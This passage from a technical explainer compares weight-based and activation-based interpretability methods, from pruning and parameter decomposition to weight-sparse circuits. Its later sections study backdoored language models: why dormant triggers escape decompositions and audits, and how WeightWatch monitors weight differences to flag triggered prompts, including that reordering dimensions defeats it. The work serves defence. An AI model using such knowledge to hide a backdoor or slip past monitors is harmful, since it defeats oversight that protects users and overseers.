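average of ‖Wx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀSv₁) + σ₂²(v₂ᵀSv₂) + …

S is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row j and column k is the average of xⱼxₖ. The term vᵢᵀSvᵢ is the mean squared size of the input along vᵢ. The weights determine σᵢ and vᵢ, but S comes from data.

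If the inputs are spread evenly, vᵢᵀSvᵢ is the same number for every direction, and the singular values alone give the right ranking. If they are uneven, the order can reverse:

| Direction | Singular value | Mean squared input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 0.01 | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| v₂ | 1 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The direction with the smaller singular value produces 98% of the average squared output.

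The length of a layer's output is also not the same as its effect on the model, because later layers read some directions strongly and ignore others. Let g be the gradient of some metric, such as the logit difference, with respect to the layer's output. To first order, each piece contributes

σᵢ × (vᵢ·x) × (g·uᵢ)

to the metric. If the later layers ignore u₂, the direction that produces 98% of the output has no effect at all.

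Nonlinear layers make the gradient g vary between inputs, so averaging vᵢ·x and g·uᵢ separately can be misleading. Suppose that on half of the inputs vᵢ·x is 2, but the later ReLU that reads uᵢ is off, so g·uᵢ is 0. On the other half, the ReLU is on and g·uᵢ is 1, but vᵢ·x is 0. The mean squared input is 2 and the average gradient is 0.5, yet removing this piece never changes the output. An analyst has to measure both factors on the same inputs, as attribution patching does.

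### Pruning as a test of the two rankings

Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. This makes it a convenient test, because a good ranking should find weights that the model can lose without much damage. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and needs no data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced an alternative called Wanda, which scores the weight from input j to output i as

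score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. Removing this weight changes output i by Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so the squared score is proportional to the mean squared change. Wanda therefore applies the calculation above to individual inputs instead of singular directions.

The activation term matters because the inputs in large language models are very uneven. Once models reach about 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of the hidden state have values about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.01 on one of these dimensions can contribute as much to the output as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one.

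Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of several models, without retraining, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better):

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |

Some of the difference comes from how each method groups weights for ranking. In the results above, magnitude pruning ranks all the weights in a layer together, while Wanda ranks the weights of each output separately. When both methods ranked the weights of each output separately, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was 13.41 with magnitude pruning and 7.26 with Wanda.

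Both methods gave exactly 8.86 when comparing only weights that read the same input, because the activation term is then the same for every weight in the comparison and the two rankings are identical. This grouping closes 84% of the gap between 17.29 and 7.26 without using any data. Weight sizes are evidently a useful guide to where a given input matters most, but a poor one to which inputs matter.

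Newer comparisons also find that Wanda outperforms magnitude pruning at higher levels of pruning, though both methods eventually fail. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights gives a perplexity of 77 with Wanda and about 50,000 with magnitude pruning. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. With 90% of the weights removed, Wanda's perplexity is 6,477.

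At that level, Randrianantenaina and colleagues reach a perplexity of 21 with their own method, which multiplies each weight's size by the average size of the loss gradient. The gradient accounts for the effect of later layers, but the method also removes weights in 32 stages and retrains a small part of the model between them. Retraining probably explains most of the improvement, since fully retraining the Wanda-pruned model lowers its perplexity from 6,477 to 31. Still, their gradient-based score beat magnitude alone in a direct comparison, and its advantage grew as they removed more weights. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gain from Wanda++, which adds gradients computed within each transformer block and lowers Wanda's perplexity by up to 32%.

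These tests all measure performance on ordinary text, which favors scores computed from ordinary text. In the five-input network, Wanda would first delete the output weights of the dormant h2 and the dead h3, while magnitude pruning would start with the useful weight on h1.

### Describing features from their weights

Transcoder features allow a more direct comparison, because an analyst can trace the inputs to a feature either through the weights or on a particular prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, feature 8684 in layer 20 responds to variants of the word "all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues built one graph of its connections from the weights and another from a run on "The team completed all".

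Both graphs contained two strong upstream connections, from feature 8684 in layer 18 and feature 4888 in layer 16. Both also contained a connection from feature 1735 in layer 0 to the layer-18 feature. The graph from the prompt included other edges that depended on the preceding words.

The weights were misleading about which tokens directly activate the layer-20 feature. Its strongest connections to the vocabulary were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activates it. On the prompt, its largest input came from the embedding of "all" (8.91), followed by the layer-18 feature (8.03). The mismatch may arise because the prompt's graph includes paths through attention heads, which a dot product between the embedding and the feature leaves out.

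The layer-18 feature was much easier to interpret. The weights connected it to "All", "all" and "ALL", and on the prompt, the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67, over seven times as much as any other input. WeightLens also uses this kind of indirect route, adding the tokens of strongly connected earlier features to the candidates it validates by running the model.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated about 250 features per layer, using a language model as the judge. They compared weight-based descriptions from WeightLens with descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activate each feature. The WeightLens descriptions generally did as well or better on two measures: whether a language model could use them to write text that activated the feature, and whether the feature responded more to text matching the description than to random text. The activation-based descriptions covered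 more of what each feature responds to, which suggests that many features also respond to contexts that the weight-based descriptions miss.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These features were also easier for activation-based methods to describe, so WeightLens's good scores partly reflect which features it can describe. The validation step also makes the agreement look stronger, because it discards tokens for which the weights and the model's behavior disagree.

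This step sometimes discards the right words. One Gemma feature fires on Python code that draws plots, and the weights connect it to an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". These words don't activate the later feature on their own, so WeightLens rejects them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature and often appears in the texts that activate it strongly, but explains only part of the feature's behavior.

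For features that depend on context, the researchers' other method, CircuitLens, runs the model and traces which earlier tokens contributed through which attention heads. It then removes the other tokens and asks a language model to describe the pattern. One feature in layer 12 appeared to respond to a mix of people and things. The tokens that contributed through attention showed that the text had either mentioned each one earlier or marked it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former".

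CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on later words. For example, one layer-21 feature activates on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". CircuitLens descriptions improved with a larger dataset, but those based on 24 million tokens were still competitive with activation-based descriptions that used 2.3 billion. Adding tokens from WeightLens made the results less sensitive to the choice of dataset.

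The accuracy of a feature's description does not show whether the feature matters. Changing a single feature rarely affected the model's output much, so all the methods scored poorly on predicting that effect.

### Parts that changed and parts that matter

In a fine-tuned model, the weights that changed can be in different components from the activations that produce the new behavior. A small network shows why. Its input x is 1, and it computes

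u = a·x, v = u, w = b·x, output = v.

Fine-tuning raises a from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 5, which raises the output from 0 to 1. We can then copy either a unit's activation or its weights from the fine-tuned network into the original:

| Unit | Change in its weight | New output restored by copying its activation | New output restored by copying its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 100% | 100% |
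| v | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| w | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Here unit u carries the new skill, unit v relays it, and unit w has changed without affecting the output. Ranking units by how much their weights changed puts w first. Copying activations gives u and v the same score, although fine-tuning did not change v's weights.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and ran it on a prompt. They then measured how far its internal state moved toward that of the tuned model, along a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction. They computed this direction by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. The method therefore combines both approaches, using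 the weight difference to select candidates and prompts to score them.

In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations and copying weights identified sets of components with limited overlap for the instruction to write in capital letters. Copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. This is consistent with the idea that the skill is in the neurons and the heads pass on their output.

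To test this idea, the researchers traced back from the 20 highest-scoring heads to the neurons whose weight changes best supplied each head. For the capital-letters task, the overlap between these neurons and the ones found by copying weights was 51% on average and 78% for the best-matching head. The average over all six tasks was 35%. Some overlap would be likely even without this division of labor, since both searches use the weight changes and the same target direction.

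The study has other limitations. The method copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, partly because many models share key and value weights between heads. This difference makes it easier for neurons to appear to carry the skill. Copying one component at a time can also miss changes that work only together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that ablating a small group of early neurons could suddenly destroy the behavior, even though no single neuron accounted for it. They also studied only six instructions for which they could find a reliable direction.

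Testing every neuron this way took about 20 days on three consumer GPUs for the 13-billion-parameter model, while an approximation that multiplies each weight change by a gradient took 28 seconds. The two methods shared about half of their top 1,000 neurons in that model and 80% in the smallest one. The approximation is useful for choosing which neurons to test, but it can miss a large share of the important ones.

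In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) copied activations into Pythia-410M from versions of it fine-tuned to answer math problems, general-knowledge questions or biomedical questions. The candidate components were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers, and the measure was how much copying raised the probability of the reference answer followed by an end-of-text token.

| Training questions | Improvement recovered by five components | By 16 components | Share of improvement due to the end-of-text token |
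|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| General knowledge | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical | 103% | 102% | 62% |

Figures above 100% mean that the patched model did slightly better than the fine-tuned one. On the general-knowledge and biomedical questions, the models had mainly learned to stop after answering. Their answers were no better than those of a predictor that ignores the question and uses the overall frequency of each answer. The concentration of the improvement in five components therefore does not show that those components hold biomedical knowledge. On math, where the end-of-text token matters little, the improvement was spread more widely.

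Asiaee also compared the blocks (each an attention layer and its MLP) whose weights changed most with those containing the highest-scoring heads. When each method selected six of the 24 blocks, the typical overlap was one block, compared with an average of 1.5 for two random selections. The second method used only the heads' scores, although MLP layers were often among the most important components. Including them might have increased the overlap.

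Large changes in activations were also an unreliable guide. In a larger biomedical model, copying the five components whose activations had changed most made the answers less likely than in the base model. In small transformers where only three known heads had been trained, ranking heads by activation change identified those three perfectly. The ranking failed more often once Asiaee added copies of those heads and greatly weakened the copies' outputs, because the copies' activations changed just as strongly but had little effect.

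Knowing which components changed is enough in one case. Asiaee proved that if fine-tuning changes only certain components, copying all of their activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model's outputs exactly on every input. But ordinary full fine-tuning changes almost every component, so knowing which ones changed would not narrow the search.

The blocks that patching identified as important were also no better to retrain than random blocks. Asiaee trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights, on both sets of blocks. On math, the adapters on the patching-selected blocks did slightly worse, with a loss of 1.310 compared with 1.278 for random blocks. On the other two tasks, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

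In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared changes in attention patterns and layer representations with scores from edge attribution patching. Across four models and three kinds of task, the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the highest scores, and the correlation was weak. The study didn't compare weight changes with these scores, and a layer's attention can change because its input from earlier layers changes, even if its own weights stay the same. The result therefore doesn't show how well weight changes predict importance.

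### Where agreement is more likely

The two kinds of method agree better on components that read or write directions corresponding to tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, WeightLens could describe many features in the early layers but few in layer 12. It did better again in later layers, where some features link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for". For most token-to-token relations, MAPS scores also agreed well with the heads' measured outputs.

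Context makes agreement harder because it changes which connections are active. CircuitLens grouped the texts that activate each Gemma feature by which earlier components contributed. Features in layer 0 had an average of 1.05 groups, so one set of connections usually explained the feature. In layer 7 the average was 4.5. The weights may include all of these connections, but only running the model shows which ones are responsible on a given text.

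Uneven inputs are the easiest problem to correct, at least for ordinary behavior. With a single sample of text, Wanda reached a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B, close to the 7.26 with 128 samples. Smaller networks may need less correction because they lack the extremely large activations found in language models. This may partly explain why Hod and colleagues found little overall difference between clustering image classifiers by weights and by activations.

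Whether the methods agree also depends on the basis, meaning the set of directions or units being ranked. Suppose an output adds two inputs with weights of 1, and the inputs are always equal and opposite. Wanda gives both weights a high score, but removing them together changes nothing because their contributions cancel. The singular direction for this output is the sum of the two inputs, which is always zero, so ranking by singular direction correctly assigns it no contribution. Transcoder features have a different problem, since many of their large virtual weights are interference weights.

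An analyst who has the second-moment matrix S can choose a basis in which the two rankings agree about output size by decomposing WS^½ instead of W, where S^½ is the matrix whose square is S. In the example with singular values of 3 and 1, the new singular values are 0.3 and 2, and their squares are the measured contributions of 0.09 and 4. A direction that never appears in the data used to compute S still gets a value of zero.

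## Can weights be divided into working parts, and how much data does that take?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the originals. Ideally each piece does one job, so the network would produce the same output on any given input using only a few pieces. The pieces consist of weights, but choosing them requires a lot of text data.

Each piece has rank one, which means that it reads a single input direction v and writes a single output direction u. Given an input x, it contributes (v·x)u. Singular value decomposition produces pieces like this, but there are many other ways to split a matrix. The matrix used earlier to explain singular vectors turns (x1, x2) into (3x1, 4x1 + 5x2). Two ways to split it are:

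- by singular vectors, with one piece reading x1 + x2 and the other reading x1 − x2;
- by columns, with one piece reading x1 and writing (3, 4), and the other reading x2 and writing (0, 5).

If every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input uses one piece of the column split but two pieces of the singular-vector split. If every input is either (1, 1) or (1, −1), each uses two pieces of the column split and one of the singular-vector split. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split, so the method has to use the inputs.

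### How the pieces are learned

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It divided all of a network's weights at once, so each component could take as much memory as the network itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces of individual matrices. It removed random amounts of each piece to test whether the piece was needed. Researchers tried both methods mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

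VPD writes each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. Training pushes Δ toward zero and treats it as something the network should never need. The number of pieces can exceed the number of rows or columns. For instance, the output matrix of each MLP layer has at most 768 singular directions, but VPD gave it 3,584 pieces. The pieces don't have to be perpendicular, so they can match features in superposition, which singular vectors can't.

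A second neural network, the importance function, takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece a score g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A score of 1 means the piece is necessary there, and 0 means any amount of it should be removable. The stated dimensions imply that this network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being explained.

Two penalties keep the scores low. One adds up the scores, each raised to a power, so that few pieces count as important at each position. The other penalizes pieces that are important too often, because a single rank-one piece can perform two unrelated functions. If a piece is important s times in a batch, this penalty is roughly s × log₂(1 + s). A piece needed 8 times adds 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25, while two pieces needed 4 times each add a total of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 19. Splitting the piece therefore lowers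 this penalty if its two functions occur on different text.

To check the scores, VPD multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays whole, and a piece with a score of 0 can take any strength. Training penalizes any difference between the next-token probabilities of this altered model and those of the original. It picks some values of r at random and others by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible.

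The adversarial choice matters because removing all the unimportant pieces together can hide mistakes. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the score by 3, so VPD must count both as important. The same test rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a made-up piece for every training text. It would reproduce the outputs perfectly with only the right piece on, but would fail when the other pieces were partly on too.

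Giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 unused pieces each contribute a little interference, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. Together they cancel, but an adversary could keep only the positive ones, which add up to 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune them to the noise on one text. They aren't sure how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

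### What the decomposition found in a small model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 had an average importance above one millionth, and the model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token position.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
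|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. That is a noticeable loss, though 205 pieces per position is a very short description of what the model does.

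The decomposition holds up less well when the search for harmful removals runs longer. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Evidently, the model needs some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But they trained VPD to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained transcoders on the final predictions as well, VPD's lead disappeared. One set of transcoders increased the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

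However, those transcoders were sensitive to changes in their input. Some were trained on the original model's residual stream, and others on a stream that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained on the original stream raised the loss by about 3 when they ran on a stream with errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. This makes sense because VPD keeps the model's own architecture and only turns parts of it down, while transcoders can learn to compensate for one another's errors.

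As capacity grew eightfold, the number of pieces VPD used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion.

The pieces VPD finds still depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with new random seeds, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions. For transcoders trained layer by layer, the average was 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally valid, but an auditor should still hesitate to call any one of them the model's true list of parts.

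### Attention that spans several heads

Most pieces of an attention matrix extend across all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make the model attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them. One head attends to recent tokens most strongly, and an analyst who studies heads one at a time would probably label it the "previous token head" and not look for the same behavior in the others.

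Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It aligns with two key pieces, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there", and these query-key pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The pairs operate mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The query piece also responds to the verb in "she is", but it usually matters little there because neither key piece is active.

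The researchers found these pairs by multiplying the write directions of query and key pieces. Once the pieces exist, this is almost a static analysis. They needed text data only to tell whether a pair increases or decreases attention, which depends on the sign of each piece's typical activation.

### Six pieces or 150?

VPD's adversary also changes the results of ordinary circuit searches. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction without an adversary and found only six. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb. Running the model on these six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

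The six pieces are an incomplete explanation. They push toward "her" but leave out whatever stops the rest of the model from predicting something else. When an adversary could turn the other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was then 0.443. The circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, which favored the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did, may be incomplete in the same way.

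### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Six pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with a direction that promotes the letter "o", and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

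They compared this with LoRA adapters trained to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers say they picked the emoticon task because the model had pieces devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that this piece is labeled correctly, but ordinary fine-tuning is still the better way to edit a model when there are enough examples.

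### How much text the method needs

VPD used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model. The importance scores, both penalties on those scores, and the test of whether the altered model still makes the same predictions all depend on this text. Only the penalty on the remainder can be computed from the weights alone.

The five-input network outputs h1 + 5 h2 + 8 h3, and its dormant rule depends on h2 and h3, which are always zero on ordinary data. An auditor would want three separate pieces, one for each unit, but a single piece that computes h1 + 5 h2 + 8 h3 is just as good on ordinary data. It adds up to the original weights, it is important only when h1 is active, and no adversary can make it fail. Training therefore does not favor separating the dormant rule from the ordinary one, and anyone who labels the piece by the inputs that activate it will call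 it "h1".

The rule's weights are still there, because the pieces and the remainder always add up to the original matrix. In a real model they could be in a piece that also does something ordinary, in the remainder, or among the 28,940 pieces that the small model rarely or never needed. An auditor could search those pieces, but there is no reason to expect a piece that text never uses to be tidy or to do only one job.

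A trigger that appears occasionally might get a piece of its own. If it appeared once in 10 million tokens, VPD would process it about 1,300 times. The piece would still fall below the researchers' cutoff of one in a million for counting a piece as in use, so an auditor would have to lower the cutoff to find it.

The importance function has a related weakness. It is trained on ordinary text, so it could give a low score to a piece that matters only when the trigger is present. The original and decomposed models would then behave differently on the trigger, but an auditor would notice this only if they already had the trigger.

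These consequences for audits are inferences that the results above don't test, because those results come from text like the training text and from short prompts about ordinary grammar and code. Bushnaq and colleagues do note that decomposing a model on only a subset of its data would miss some of its pieces, which is consistent with these inferences.

### Tying the pieces to activation features

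Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, rely on activations even more. They argue that the weights alone can't show which pieces a model uses, so their method, ASPD, ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations. A single encoder learns both, and when it switches a feature on, it also switches on the matching piece of the weight matrix. ASPD trains the active pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, which gives each matrix in a deep model a more direct training signal than VPD's comparison of the model's final predictions.

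They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens per decomposition. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
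| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

ASPD's pieces were also better for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most responsible for one feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. The figure for VPD was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

VPD may have done poorly on the larger models partly because of the setup. Its developers say several settings need careful tuning for each new model, and they decomposed all the matrices together rather than one on its own. But when Cao and colleagues tried a more favorable way of deciding when a piece is active, VPD's scores on the larger models stayed close to chance. So far, the evidence that VPD works comes from small models.

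ASPD's training does not require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, so they can omit a direction that never matters on the training text. This is an important drawback for an auditor, because ASPD might leave out a dormant rule entirely, whereas VPD might only put it in an obscure place. Cao and colleagues also score the connection between two pieces by how much they are active together, so a connection that no text uses would score zero, as it does under ERA and TWERA.

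### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

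The researchers found the circuit for each task by removing as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss on that task low. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

One circuit of 9 connections closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

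Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match leading models. They have also tried training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations, and used it to change the ordinary model's behavior on two tasks. But a sparse model trained this way on ordinary text might not copy a behavior that the text never triggers.

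Sparse weights could reduce the need for task data, at least for the simplest functions. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

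The small circuits may also be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori reproduced the main results but found that removing parts can produce a circuit that wasn't really present in the model. Parts of a circuit could do a different job than in the full model, and circuits could behave very differently from the model on inputs only slightly unlike those used to find them. As with the six-piece explanation of "her", a search that rewards a small circuit and good performance can find something that does the task differently from the model.

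*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests each weight on the full range of training text. This should reveal weights that do different jobs in different contexts, but it would reveal a dormant rule only if the text contained the rule's trigger.

### Do these parts predict behavior on new kinds of text?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that activation-based methods make it hard to predict how a model will behave on text unlike the text used to study it. A transcoder is a different function from the layer it replaces, so it isn't guaranteed to match that layer on other text. Pieces of the real weights seem safer because all the pieces and the remainder together reproduce the original model exactly on every input.

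But that guarantee covers the full set of pieces, and an explanation uses only some of them. The importance function selects those pieces, and it learned to do so from text. VPD's robustness to errors in other layers is encouraging, but that result is for familiar text. A direct test would decompose a model using one kind of text, such as English prose, train transcoders on the same text, and compare how well the decomposition and the transcoders predict the model's behavior on another kind, such as code.

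The best example of a successful prediction comes from the bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list twice, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close the list only once. Both predictions were correct, and the second failure appeared in the full model as well as in the circuit.

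They made these predictions by understanding a calculation that the model already used on ordinary code. The unusual inputs pushed that calculation beyond the range where it works. A backdoor can depend on a mechanism that ordinary text never activates, and even a perfect understanding of the bracket circuit would not reveal such a mechanism.

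## What does a weight change reveal about what fine-tuning added?

In the five-input network, subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones located the dormant rule without using its trigger. An auditor who has the original version of a real model can do the same, and the subtraction also removes most of the accidental connections that could hide such a rule.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the first row of the matrix used earlier to explain singular vectors, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), to (3, 0.3). The singular values go from 6.7 and 2.2 to 6.8 and 2.0, and the main input direction still points almost exactly along (1, 1). Someone who had only the new matrix couldn't tell which part was new. Subtracting the original matrix from the new one leaves a single nonzero entry, 0.3, so the decomposition of the difference has one piece, which multiplies x2 by 0.3 and adds the result to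 the first output.

Training can produce simple differences like this one. Suppose fine-tuning repeatedly corrects a layer's output on one input vector a. Each gradient step adds a correction vector c multiplied by aᵀ, so after T steps the total change is

ΔW = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) aᵀ.

This matrix responds to only one input direction and changes the output along only one direction, however many training steps there are. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) offers this argument as an intuition for why the top singular vectors of a weight difference might correspond to new behaviors. Real weight differences are more complicated because fine-tuning uses many inputs and also changes the earlier layers that produce them.

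Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because it cancels out. Subtraction also requires the two models' internal dimensions to line up, and an attacker can reorder the fine-tuned model's dimensions without changing its behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this would defeat their method, though the weight difference would then be suspiciously large.

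### Directions from weights, alarms from traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a fine-tuned model while people use it:

1. In each layer, subtract the old weights from the new for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention layer and one in the MLP.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
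3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
4. Flag any later conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

For example, if a direction's similarity stays between −0.10 and 0.15 on ordinary conversations, a prompt that pushes it to 0.40 raises an alarm. This is a mixed method because it gets the directions from the weights alone but has to run the model to set the ranges and raise alarms.

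Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They counted how often it raised an alarm by the end of the model's reply to a triggered prompt.

| How the backdoor got into the model | Setups | Triggered completions flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
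| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 100% in two, 93% in one | 0.6% |
| Poisoned training on human feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The weakest result came from an adapter that responds to any of three triggers: "BadMagic", "2024" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. When they trained a similar adapter with three rare triggers, the share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words are at most part of the explanation.

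Results also depend on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, WeightWatch flagged only 56% of triggered completions in one of the fully fine-tuned setups. The training data had made those models incoherent, and the figure rose to 100% after Zhong and Raghunathan retrained them on better data.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If ordinary conversations all come from the same distribution, the chance that the nth one falls outside any of t ranges is at most about 2t/n, because it could set a new high or a new low on each. WeightWatch monitors 29 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter models, with 40 directions per layer and separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, for a total of 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 10%. The measured rates are much lower, probably because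 one unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

In one backdoored model, a direction from the layer 4 weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Computing this direction required no triggered prompts. Principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation in the activations, could also separate the prompts when the sample included 313 triggered ones, but not when it included only 10. However, the direction from the weight difference was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, and the weights don't show which of more than a thousand directions belongs to a backdoor.

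So WeightWatch is better suited to catching a backdoor in use than to finding one beforehand. A monitor works best if the trigger never appears in the conversations that set the ranges, since otherwise its effects count as normal. An auditor looks for strange behavior in those same conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan say that such an audit can't detect a backdoor if no example contains its trigger. Even a monitor is most likely to catch the trigger the first time someone uses it, because step 4 widens the range afterward.

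### Unlearned topics and public models

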